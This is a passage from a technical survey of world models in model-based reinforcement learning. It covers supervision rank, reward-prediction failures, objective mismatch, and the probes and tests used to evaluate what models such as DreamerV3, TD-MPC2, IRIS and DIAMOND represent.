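The missing information matters as soon as the agent acts. The states $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 2)$ both have a reward of 1, so they share a latent state. If an action doubles $x_1$ and changes nothing else, the next reward is 2 from the first state and 1 from the second, so the latent dynamics cannot predict which reward will follow.

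Suppose the model must also predict a second quantity,

$$y = \frac{x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4}{2},$$

which has variance 1 and no correlation with the reward. A latent state that contains both $r$ and $y$ explains $1/4 + 1/4 = 50\%$ of each variable. Two more targets of this kind, with the signs $+-+-$ and $+--+$, would raise the figure to 75% and then 100%.

The second target can help even if it is correlated with the reward. If it is $x_1$, a probe recovers all of $x_1$ and a third of each of the others, which is still 50% on average. But a second target equal to three times the reward adds nothing, and neither does a larger weight on the reward loss.

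Predicting later rewards can give an agent more training targets from the same reward function. Suppose $x_1$ keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, $x_2$ keeps 60%, $x_3$ keeps 30% and $x_4$ keeps none. The expected reward one step later is then half of $0.9x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.3x_3$, which is a different combination of the variables from the current reward. Predicting the current reward and the next three would require all four variables. If all four variables shrank at the same rate, the expected later rewards would be multiples of the current one, and one number would still be enough. An agent like MuZero, which predicts rewards, values and a policy over several steps, therefore probably learns more from one reward function than the single-step example suggests.

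### Supervision rank

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, calls the number of independent quantities in a training target its supervision rank. Let $L$ be the vector of variables that the task requires, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_L$, and let the target be a set of weighted sums of them, $Y = U^\top L$. Then

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \mathrm{rank}(\mathrm{Cov}(Y)) = \mathrm{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U).$$

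In the example above, $r$ and $y$ together have rank 2, while $r$ and $3r$ have rank 1. The rank also depends on the data. If only $x_1$ varies in the training set, $r$ and $y$ both reduce to $x_1/2$ plus a constant, and their joint rank falls to 1.

A loss can add up the errors on many different targets, so the fact that it is a single number doesn't limit the rank. Similarly, in value equivalence, each additional value function can place another constraint on the model.

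Vakalis separates three questions about any variable. Reachability is whether some training signal contains enough information to identify the variable. Admission is whether a probe can recover it from the trained latent state, above a threshold fixed in advance. Assignment is which signal carries it when several could. An object's colour is reachable from any frame, an instruction shown once is reachable through memory, and friction is reachable only from how objects move over time.

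To test whether a world model admits information into its latent state, Vakalis built a small DreamerV3-style model and an artificial environment. A few slowly changing variables determined part of a 64-by-64 image, and a strongly varying distractor determined the rest. A linear probe could recover the variables from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so the information was available. An extra prediction head could read only $z_t$, the random part of the latent state. When the head could also read the memory $h_t$, the model used the memory to meet the target, and the variables stayed out of $z_t$.

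With four variables and a single value target, probes recovered the four variables with an $R^2$ of 0.099 and the combination in the target with an $R^2$ of 0.487. These figures fit the arithmetic above, since a latent state that holds about half of one direction out of four should explain about $0.487/4 \approx 0.12$ of the total variance. When the target was all four variables, the $R^2$ for recovering them rose to 0.765. However, the two models also differed in head form and target encoding, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

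A cleaner experiment kept the head the same and increased the number of independent targets from one to four. The number of variables that entered the latent state rose from one to four as well. Raising the weight on a single target still installed only one, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. Vakalis then repeated the experiment through the model's value head, with these averages over three seeds:

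| Independent value targets | Variables in the latent state | $R^2$ for all four variables | $R^2$ if the model held its targets perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from the worked example. The counts are averages. In one seed with two targets, an extra variable crossed the threshold under some ways of setting it. The total value loss also grew with the number of targets, which could have affected the $R^2$ values.

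This is good evidence that a single reward can leave most of a state unlearned, but it comes from a single-author study of small models in constructed environments. The mathematics guarantees only that a linear head constrains at most as many directions as the target's rank, and the finding that nonlinear networks learned exactly that many is empirical. The definition of rank also fits weighted sums best, and Vakalis treats how to measure the rank of a nonlinear reward as an open problem.

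### When images or memory supply the variable

Supervision rank matters only for variables that the latent state would not otherwise encode. In another of Vakalis's environments, the agent had to control a system whose four variables were plainly visible in every observation. Models learned all four variables whether they were trained with reconstruction alone, with one value target, or with a full set of targets. In every paired run, the model with one value target earned at least 90% of the return of the model with the full set.

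Memory can also preserve information that the agent sees only briefly. Vakalis showed a cue early in the episode and removed it before it was needed. The recurrent memory retained the cue regardless of the training objective, although it retained less after longer delays. In a third environment, a fixed parameter affected how the system responded to actions but could not be seen in any single frame. A model trained without reward inferred the parameter from the sequence, but no longer did so when Vakalis hid the actions.

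DreamerV3's latent states on CartPole represented positions more accurately than velocities, perhaps because velocity isn't visible in a single frame and has to be inferred from a sequence.

Vakalis expected a model that could get a variable from either of two signals to use the one whose removal would raise the training loss more. To test this, Vakalis made a parameter available both directly in each frame and less directly through the system's response over time, then changed the settings to switch which signal's removal would raise the loss more. The model used the frame signal in both cases. Without the frame signal, it learned the parameter from the responses with an $R^2$ of 0.90, so it had been able to use them in the earlier cases too.

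Chance also affected whether the model learned from the responses. Near the threshold where this learning began, nine of 20 identical training runs crossed it. Two agents with the same size, data and loss can therefore differ in what they represent, which is a good reason to use many seeds when comparing model sizes.

### A variable worth 0.3% of the loss

A variable can be identifiable from the input but missing from the latent state. Vakalis showed this with an autoregressive coefficient, which sets how closely each value in a series follows the one before. The series drifts slowly when the coefficient is near 1 and jumps randomly when it is 0. The coefficient can't be determined from a single frame, but it can be estimated by averaging the products of successive values. A linear probe given those products recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.81.

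Vakalis trained five models to predict the next observation. Probes recovered almost no information about the coefficient from any of them. One model retained the current value of the series almost perfectly but did not accumulate the average that would reveal the coefficient.

The reason seems to be that the coefficient helped little with prediction. Knowing it as well as the history allowed would have cut the loss on that series by 0.041 to 0.045 nats. The series was one of seven parts of the observation, so the mean loss would have fallen by about $0.043/7 \approx 0.006$ nats out of about 1.8, or 0.32–0.35%. A network that had learned only part of the average would have gained even less, so there was probably very little gradient for it to start learning from.

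In one run, adding a head that directly predicted the coefficient solved the problem, and $R^2$ in the latent state rose to 0.78. In another, the model memorised the training episodes instead, until Vakalis increased the weight on the new loss tenfold and $R^2$ reached 0.73. The network could evidently represent the coefficient. But this analysis was exploratory. A small contribution to the loss also doesn't always keep a variable out of the latent state, since the fixed parameter in the earlier environment was represented there without such a head.

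### Collapse when reward and value train the encoder

Reward losses can also damage a representation that another loss would have preserved. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPAIL2, a method that lets robots learn to push and place objects by watching demonstrations. MPAIL2 is given no reward, so it trains a reward network to score the demonstrations above the robot's own behaviour. Its encoder and latent dynamics learn only by predicting future latent states.

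In a simulated block-pushing task, the team let the reward and value losses train the encoder too, as TD-MPC2 does. They scaled these gradients to match the size of the prediction gradient, so that neither would dominate. In four of five seeds, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank to nearly a single point for part of training, which never happened in the original version. During this collapse, the reward network could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own data, so it gave the policy no useful guidance. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

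This collapse is a more severe failure than low supervision rank, which at least preserves the combination of variables that the reward depends on. But it doesn't show that ordinary rewards cause collapse, because MPAIL2's encoder learned from a reward network that changed throughout training. TD-MPC2 trains its encoder the same way under fixed rewards and solves many tasks.

### When the model misses the reward

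A model can also fail in the opposite way, by reconstructing its observations but missing the rewards. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found this in DreamerV3, whose reward head missed most of the large, rare rewards in four settings: a series of robot-arm tasks called RoboDesk, a robot hand turning a block, a wheel loader moving rocks, and the survival game Crafter.

Part of the difficulty is predicting when the reward comes. In RoboDesk, it comes at the moment a block first touches a bin, and the frames before and after that moment look almost the same. Under a squared-error loss, predicting a reward of 1 one step late counts as two errors, a missed reward and a false one, for a total loss of 2. Always predicting zero gives a loss of only 1. If the model can predict that the reward will come within the next five steps but not when, the best prediction is 0.2 at each step, which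 reduces the loss only from 1 to 0.8.

Lee and colleagues' method, DreamSmooth, spreads each reward over neighbouring steps while keeping the total the same. Spreading a reward of 1 evenly over nine steps changes the losses as follows:

| Prediction | Loss with the exact reward | Loss with the smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 0.111 |
| Right size, one step late | 2 | 0.025 |

With smoothing, a slightly mistimed reward prediction is much better than none. DreamerV3 then predicted rewards more accurately for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached, and its performance improved on the RoboDesk, hand and wheel loader tasks. Before smoothing, the RoboDesk policy had learned the first task and got stuck, and the reward head had not reliably detected completion of the second. Other losses for the reward head didn't fix the problem, so squared error doesn't fully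 explain it. Sampling the rare rewards more often helped, but less than smoothing.

In Crafter, two of the three kinds of smoothing improved reward prediction but lowered the agent's performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models also predicted more rewards that never came. Enough false positives can outweigh the benefit of detecting more real rewards.

These results show that low losses elsewhere in the world model don't guarantee accurate reward predictions. They don't establish that DreamerV3's representation was good while its reward predictions were bad, because the team didn't probe the latent states. *HarmonyDream* (2023) describes a related imbalance where either the observation loss or the reward loss can dominate training. Its method adjusts the weights of the two losses automatically, and agents that used it learned from less experience on robot tasks, Atari and a Minecraft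 task.

### Errors in imagined reward

A policy trained on imagined rollouts depends on the reward head being right about predicted latent states, which may differ from any that the encoder has produced. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the damage done by reward errors from the damage done by errors in the dynamics. For a deterministic environment, they prove that the gap between a policy's real and imagined return is at most

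$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state. The constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ limit how quickly the reward, the policy and the dynamics change between nearby inputs.

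With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the reward term is $333\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$, so a model that overestimates every reward by 0.01 overestimates the return of an endless episode by about 3.3. The dynamics term requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1, which means that nearby states can hardly move apart at this discount factor. An upright pole violates that condition because small differences in its angle grow. The bound is also loose, typically about 65 times the real gap in 525 small test cases where it applied.

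Timor and colleagues show that random reward errors with an average of zero leave the policy gradient correct on average, and more imagined rollouts reduce the noise. More rollouts don't remove systematic errors that favour some behaviours over others. Adding the same amount to every reward does little harm in a task of fixed length, because it doesn't change which policy is best.

Han and colleagues measured how reward predictions worsen as a model predicts further ahead, using a real robot pushing a block. Starting from a real observation, they rolled the latent dynamics forward along the robot's recorded actions and compared the predicted rewards with those the same reward network gave to the real frames. As a share of the reward's spread within an episode, the error grew from 7% after one step to 43% after seven. Early in training, the model's predictions beyond one step were less accurate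 than repeating the last reward. Since the reward network was the same in both cases, the growing error came from the predicted latent states.

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a much larger error. Khassanov trained DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal in a maze. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, which was 50 times the average reward of 0.030 in the replay buffer. The agent still earned almost nothing in the actual maze.

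The ratio is a poor measure because its denominator is close to zero. It was already 50 after 100,000 steps, when the two averages were 0.10 and 0.002 and the difference between them was 15 times smaller than the later value of 1.47. That difference is more informative, though it needs replication. Khassanov also found that the divergence between DreamerV3's forecasts and its encoder's output fell from 1.00 to 0.15 as the imagined rewards grew. A low divergence is usually taken as a sign of a good model. The proposal to use the divergence as an early warning has weaker support, since almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

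*WoVR* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots trained inside a video world model. Over long rollouts, the model can generate a plausible video of a task succeeding when the same actions would fail in reality, and the policy then learns to produce the false success. WoVR starts many of its rollouts near important moments, such as when the robot touches an object, so that fewer errors build up beforehand.

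In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent that replans at every step had only a small gap between predicted and real return on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, over three seeds with ten episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and constant replanning. The evidence comes from only one task, but it suggests that severe exploitation of imagined reward depends on how far ahead the agent relies on its model's predictions.

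### Small objects and predicting the next embedding

Reconstruction provides thousands of targets per frame, so its supervision rank can be very high. But it weights errors by pixel, so it can neglect small objects like the ball in Pong. In *Small Features Matter*, Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this by adding a loss to DreamerV3 for predicting future embeddings, the vectors that the encoder computes from observations. They report better results on Atari and on control tasks with distracting visuals.

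Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, removed reconstruction altogether. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, uses a transformer to predict the embedding of the next observation from the history so far. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch, between dimension $i$ of the predicted embedding and dimension $j$ of the real one. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

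The first sum is zero when the model predicts every dimension perfectly, up to scale and average. The second penalises dimensions that duplicate one another. If a two-dimensional embedding contained the cart's position twice and the model predicted it perfectly, all four correlations would be 1 and the loss would be $2\lambda$. If it contained two uncorrelated quantities and the model predicted both perfectly, the loss would be zero. The loss therefore favours a target with many independent parts, unlike a single reward.

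An object's size in pixels no longer determines its weight in the loss, but the loss doesn't require the embedding to contain the ball. If the encoder leaves the ball out, the model can still predict the next embedding perfectly.

Bredis and colleagues compared NE-Dreamer with DreamerV3 at 12 million parameters. NE-Dreamer earned much higher returns on four first-person navigation tasks that require memory, and about the same on the DeepMind Control Suite. When NE-Dreamer was trained to match the current embedding instead of the next one, it lost nearly all its advantage. The team also trained a decoder on frozen latent states to see what they contained. In the examples shown in the paper, objects that mattered to the task stayed in NE-Dreamer's latent states but appeared and then faded in DreamerV3's.

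So the clearest benefit is in remembering things over time. The team say tasks that depend on fine visual detail, where a small object would matter most, remain untested.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Crafter with a different embedding loss. It also includes a case where the reward provides most of the training signal. The score below gives more weight to achievements that agents rarely reach.

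| World-model training | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Embedding prediction instead of reconstruction | 16.2% |
| Embedding prediction, with reward gradients blocked | 12.7% |
| Neither reconstruction nor embedding prediction | 3.2% |

The last agent still learned from the reward, the continuation flag and DreamerV3's two losses on the next latent state. Its low score is what one would expect if those signals left most of the useful state unlearned, although Hauri and Zenke measured performance, not what a probe could recover. Blocking the reward gradients also lowered the score, but by much less, so reward contributed something to the representation. Embedding prediction wasn't better on every measure. Its total reward was 9.8, compared with 11.7 for DreamerV3, whose results came from earlier publications.

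### What a larger model could change

A larger latent state can hold more variables, but size alone does not train the model to encode them. In the four-variable example, a latent state of 100 numbers can predict the reward perfectly if one of them equals $r$. The reward loss then does not constrain the other 99.

Extending this to full-sized agents is an inference, because Vakalis tested it only in a synthetic setting, by widening a model's latent state. The number of variables the model learned rose with width until it reached the supervision rank, then stayed there even when the latent state was several times wider than necessary. In a related experiment with image-like observations, the model generalised poorly to new rollouts, and Vakalis doesn't count that experiment as support.

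Two other results are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues enlarged DreamerV3's reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280, without changing the rest of the world model, and found a negligible effect on performance. On real robot data, MPAIL2's latent state had 512 dimensions but effectively used only about a dozen. Neither experiment tested a larger encoder, which could give different results.

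A larger encoder might keep more of its input by accident, because even untrained networks can pass on much of what they receive. A probe might then recover variables the model wasn't trained to keep, but later training could overwrite them. A larger model might also learn variables that a small one misses because learning them barely reduces the loss. If 95% of the loss comes from randomness that no model can predict, a variable that accounts for 0.3% of the total accounts for 6% of the part that training can still remove. That share grows as the model learns everything else. Vakalis didn't vary model size in the experiment with the neglected coefficient, so it is unclear whether a larger network would have learned it.

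Size could also help indirectly, because a more capable agent may collect data from situations where more of the environment varies and affects reward. That would raise the supervision rank without any change to the loss. Training on more tasks should raise it more directly, as long as their rewards depend on different combinations of variables. If supervision rank has the same effect in large agents as in Vakalis's small ones, adding tasks to the 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2 should improve its representation more than adding parameters and training on a single reward would.

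## Which tests reveal failures that task scores miss

An agent can score better without representing more of its environment, so a higher return would not show that extra tasks had improved TD-MPC2's representation. Researchers have also found that a world model can become more accurate without helping the agent that plans with it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this second problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

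### Objective mismatch

A standard model-based agent solves two separate problems. It first looks for model parameters $\theta$ that maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i),$$

which is higher when the model gave more probability to the states that really followed. It then looks for actions that maximise the reward the model predicts. Every transition has the same weight in the first problem, whether the pole is about to fall or the cart is rolling along an empty stretch of rail.

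Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart-and-pole task and 2,400 of a simulated runner called half-cheetah, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned using it. Higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to go with higher reward, but likelihood on data from across the whole state space had no clear relationship to reward. In one cart-and-pole experiment, the planner's reward rose and then fell during training, even though the model's loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the training set.

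In one direct test, researchers deliberately searched for a model that kept its likelihood but earned little reward. They started with a model that had earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to minimize reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. Reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Averaging likelihood over all transitions can easily hide such a change. If the log-likelihood rises by 0.03 on 99% of transitions and falls by 2 on the other 1%, the average still rises by about 0.01, even if the agent drops the pole it is balancing on that 1%.

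Giving more weight to transitions near an expert trajectory let the agent learn from less data, but this requires having an expert trajectory beforehand. Training only on transitions very close to that trajectory worsened performance because the planner reached states that were missing from the model's training data.

In their survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that a model's predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the agent's actions. Training for value equivalence is one way to bring the objectives of accurate prediction and good actions closer together. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that a model that overfits to the agent's own behaviour is often good enough for a single task but becomes a serious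 problem if the environment changes.

One-step error can correctly predict which model size will train the better policy, as it did in the four Atari games Kim tested. The models all shared an encoder and a dataset, which probably made the prediction more reliable.

### What each test can detect

| Test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Poor behaviour in the real environment | Bad rollouts, if replanning, real experience or a value network makes up for them |
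| Reward error | Missed or invented rewards | Loss of variables that don't affect the rewards tested |
| One-step prediction loss | Errors in an action's immediate effect | Errors that grow over a rollout, or that matter in only a few states |
| Image similarity | Missing or misplaced large objects | Missing small objects, and wrong responses to actions outside the recording |
| Linear probe | Variables the latent state doesn't hold in a simple form | Bad dynamics (it can also fail a good model that encodes the state nonlinearly) |
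| Nonlinear probe | Variables missing from the latent state | Bad dynamics, unused variables, and variables the probe computed for itself |
| LRC | Rollouts that drift from the encoder's output | Variables the encoder dropped, and errors in states the test episodes don't reach |
| Intervention on the latent state | Variables the model ignores or responds to wrongly | Wrong responses, if the test only checks that predictions change |
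| Rollouts under an outside policy | Errors away from the agent's own behaviour | Uniform overestimates, if the test only compares rankings |
| Frozen-model retraining | Errors that stop a policy from learning or that it can exploit | How common the errors are, and which part of the model causes them |

LRC's limits are less obvious than those of most of these tests. On the Reacher task, Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on their own random-action data and got an LRC of 95.2% one second ahead. But when they planned with it, the arm reached 14.7% of goals set 25 steps ahead. A version trained on the data released with LeWorldModel reached 81.6% of them, even though its LRC on the same test episodes was zero. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the planner tried action sequences leading to states that random actions rarely reach. A test made up of random actions doesn't measure the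 model's errors in those states.

LRC can also improve while the representation stays poor. In one version of world2vec, lengthening the training rollouts from 1 step to 40 raised LRC on CartPole from 0 to 88.9%, but the share of the true state's variance that a nonlinear probe could explain rose only from 38.4% to 38.9%. The latent dynamics became much better at predicting a latent state that still left out much of the environment.

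For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues also use a retrieval test. They look for the predicted latent state's nearest match among the encodings of 512 random training observations and the frames of the test episode. The score is how often the nearest match is the frame that occurred. If the encoder has collapsed, all the candidates look the same and the score drops to chance. An encoder that recorded only the floor's colour would also do badly, because every frame of the episode would match equally well. The world2vec model with an LRC of 88.9% scored 37.0%.

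Image similarity has a different weakness. It usually measures only how well a model reproduces a recording when given the recorded actions. *PrimeSim* (2026), a video world model for robots, therefore includes a separate test of whether fixed policies succeed as often in the model as in a physics simulator, using the same 300 starting states in both. A classifier labels success from the generated frames, so its mistakes can also affect the result.

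*WorldGym* (2025) reports a test with policies unlike those in the training data. Adding noise to a robot policy's actions made the world model greatly overestimate the policy's success, probably because the model tended to generate successful endings for unfamiliar actions. It still ranked the policies correctly, with the least noisy first. A correct ranking would be enough for choosing a policy, but not for deciding whether that policy is safe to use.

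A high correlation between predicted and real success rates can also hide errors in how a model ranks policies. *WoVR+* (2026), which uses a world model to train robot policies, reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in the model and on a real robot, for two policies on each of three tasks. With only two policies per task, much of this correlation could come from predicting which tasks are harder rather than which policy is better. Suppose the real success rates are 90% and 80% on the first task, 50% and 40% on the second, and 20% and 10% on the third. A model that swapped the two policies' rates on every task would always rank the worse policy higher, but its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the real rates.

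In frozen-model retraining, the result depends on where the policy starts. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) describes policies that first learned from demonstrations and then trained further inside seven world models. When tested in the simulator, they all improved on the starting policy, but less than policies trained in the simulator itself. On a real robot, policies from two of the models made 25% and 30% progress through a bottle-lifting task, compared with 10% for the starting policy. Starting with a trained policy is a milder test than training from scratch because the policy already avoids many situations where the model might fail. In Lu and colleagues' Pong experiments, STORM's final model could maintain a good policy but couldn't train a new one.

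### Reading and shifting the latent states of IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines the internal representations of the world models in two Atari agents, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each image into a 4-by-4 grid of discrete tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random one. Zhang froze models trained on Breakout and Pong, then fitted linear and nonlinear probes on 10,000 frames per game to predict object positions, taking the true positions from the Atari's memory.

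The Breakout results below give the $R^2$ for the best layer of each model. A negative value is worse than always guessing the average.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
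| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled answers | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

The paddle results provide very little evidence of learning, because the probe could find the paddle just as well from raw pixels. The ball results are more informative, but the controls seem rather weak. An $R^2$ of −1.31 means the probe's squared error was more than twice that of guessing the average, which is a sign of overfitting. Each image contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe had only about 8,000 frames to train on. A probe with stronger safeguards against overfitting might have found the ball in the pixels too.

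In Pong, where there are no bricks, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Most of this information probably comes from the encoder. In Breakout, probing IRIS's tokens before they reached the transformer gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer's ten layers raised it only to 0.85.

In some layers, the results depended heavily on the type of probe. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe had an $R^2$ of −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and a nonlinear probe had 0.91, so someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the layer did not encode this position.

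To find out whether IRIS uses these variables, Zhang changed its internal state $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{w},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the direction in which the linear probe reads the variable and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. Larger shifts changed the next predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for both the ball and the paddle. At $\alpha = 40$, the change in the predictions was 0.033 nats for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball. Zhang also replaced the image tokens one at a time. The token covering the score and part of the bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens.

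This is evidence that IRIS doesn't ignore these directions. But pushing a network's internal state further in almost any direction tends to disturb its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also doesn't check whether the ball moves to the right place in the predicted image.

Zhang's probes use real frames, so they can't measure what happens in a rollout. When Lu and colleagues ran an outside policy in a DIAMOND model of Pong, it made the paddle disappear, although Zhang's probes had located the ball and paddle almost perfectly in another model of the same design.

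### Energy drift in DreamerV3

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) tested whether a model's own dynamics keep constant a physical quantity it has learned. Bao trained DreamerV3's world model on 204 videos of a freely swinging pendulum, with no rewards, actor or critic. The experiment therefore tests DreamerV3's design, and its results may not apply to an agent trained with rewards.

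Without friction, the pendulum's energy stays constant as it swings:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{6}\dot{\theta}^2 + 5\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is its angle and $\dot{\theta}$ its angular velocity. Bao searched the latent state for a function $C$ that behaves the same way, without using the true energy. The candidates were polynomials of up to degree 4 in 12 latent directions, which can contain 1,819 different terms. Bao scored them by

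$$\frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within a trajectory}}{\text{total variance of } C}.$$

If $C$ stays near 1 throughout one video and near 3 throughout another, the ratio is close to zero. If $C$ varies as much within each video as across all of them, the ratio is about 1. A second criterion, based on the direction in which the model moves its latent states, helped choose among the best candidates.

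In three trained models, the function chosen by the search correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. But in six untrained models, the same search gave correlations from 0.170 to 0.908, and four of those models passed the 0.7 threshold from Bao's earlier work. A random network can retain enough information about the angle and velocity for a flexible function to reconstruct the energy. Decoding the energy was therefore very weak evidence of learning on its own.

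Bao then trained three more models on a pendulum that lost 17% of its energy in each period to slight friction. This system has no conserved quantity, and the search did not find one. The correlation with energy fell to between 0.018 and 0.090, and the chosen function varied about 2,400 times as much within trajectories as it had without friction.

The frictionless models kept $C$ nearly constant as long as they received real frames, but let it drift in rollouts. Bao corrected the latent state $z$ after each predicted step:

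$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,(C(z) - C_0)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\|\nabla C(z)\|^2}.$$

$C_0$ is the value of $C$ at the start of the rollout, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. Suppose $C = z_1^2 + z_2^2$ started at 1 and the rollout has drifted to $z = (1.1, 0)$, where $C = 1.21$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the correction moves $z_1$ to about 1.06, which brings $C$ down to about 1.13.

At this strength, the pixel error over 50 steps fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Holding a random polynomial constant instead lowered the error in only seven of 60 trials, and the median change was an increase of 53.9%. In the models with friction, correcting the chosen function raised the error by 0.5%.

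The gains are small, perhaps because a pendulum with the right energy can still be at the wrong point in its swing. In one of the three models, three of the 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like function across the range of strengths, and one lowered the error by 21.9%. Bao has no explanation for this. The search and the correction also used the same 52 videos, so the gains could be smaller on new ones. There is good evidence that the learned quantity drifts. The evidence that this drift causes part of the prediction error is fairly good for two of the models and weak for the third.

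### TD-MPC2 compared with a memoriser

A rollout can also look accurate because the model has memorised similar trajectories. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recovered or Memorized?* with 35 TD-MPC2 models trained to swing up a pendulum. The models covered seven settings, with five seeds each, that varied the width of the latent state, the length of the training rollouts and the noise added to the data. The agent observed 32 numbers, which a fixed random network computed from the pendulum's three state variables.

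To score a rollout, Francisco and colleagues used the discrete Fréchet distance $d_F$. This is the shortest leash that would let a person follow one path while a dog follows the other, if neither turns back. Over a set of test rollouts,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_F(\text{predicted path}, \text{true path})}{\sum (\text{greatest distance of the true path from its start})}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that nothing moves scores 0. A rollout that lags behind and then catches up loses very little, so the score penalizes timing errors less than LRC does.

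The main comparison was with a memoriser, which finds the recorded observation closest to the current one, outputs what followed it, and repeats from there. The table gives the results for the three latent widths, averaged over five seeds.

| Latent width | Skill at 5 steps | Skill at 10 steps | Skill at 25 steps | Memoriser at 10 steps | Intervention error at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
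| 128 | 0.744 | 0.642 | −0.105 | 0.269 | 1.38 |
| 512 | 0.600 | 0.577 | −0.013 | 0.277 | 1.61 |
| 1,024 | 0.571 | 0.581 | 0.106 | 0.325 | 1.42 |

After correction for the number of tests, the trained models did significantly better than the memoriser in six of the seven settings at 10 steps, but in only two at 5 steps. At 25 steps, none did significantly better than predicting no motion.

A model can beat a memoriser without having the right physics. Francisco and colleagues also scored the true simulator after changing its coefficients. With the largest changes, which could alter the gravity term by a factor of up to 2.7, it still scored about 0.59 at 10 steps, roughly the same as the trained model of width 512.

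They then tested the dynamics by intervention. They replaced part of the latent state with the corresponding part from another state, made the matching change in the simulator, and compared the two responses:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|\Delta\hat{y} - \Delta y\|}{\|\Delta y\| + \delta}.$$

Here $\Delta\hat{y}$ is the model's response, $\Delta y$ is the simulator's, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A model that predicts no response has an error of about 1. If the simulator's pendulum shifts 10 degrees to the right and the model's shifts 6 degrees to the left, the error is 1.6. At 10 and 25 steps, the average error was above 1 in every setting. This test is stricter than Zhang's because a model can respond strongly to a change in its latent state and still respond wrongly.

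The models produced plausible short trajectories, but there was no evidence that they had learned the equations behind them. They may still have learned the equations. Francisco and colleagues used a linear map to convert latent states into observations, and fitted it on states in which the pendulum moved unusually fast. If the models encode the motion nonlinearly, the map could make accurate dynamics look inaccurate.

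### Probes that do the model's work, and errors on different scales

Replacing the linear map with a powerful nonlinear one creates the opposite risk. An encoder that copied the image unchanged would pass any probe strong enough to interpret images, even though it did nothing to help the latent dynamics. A probe can also combine information from different times. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave their probe three successive latent states when they tested LeWorldModel on images. If the cart is at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres in frames 0.02 seconds apart, the probe can calculate a velocity of 100 centimetres per second even if no single latent state contains it. This is fair for LeWorldModel, which also uses a three-frame context. If a model predicts from one latent state at a time, the same probe would credit it with information its dynamics don't have.

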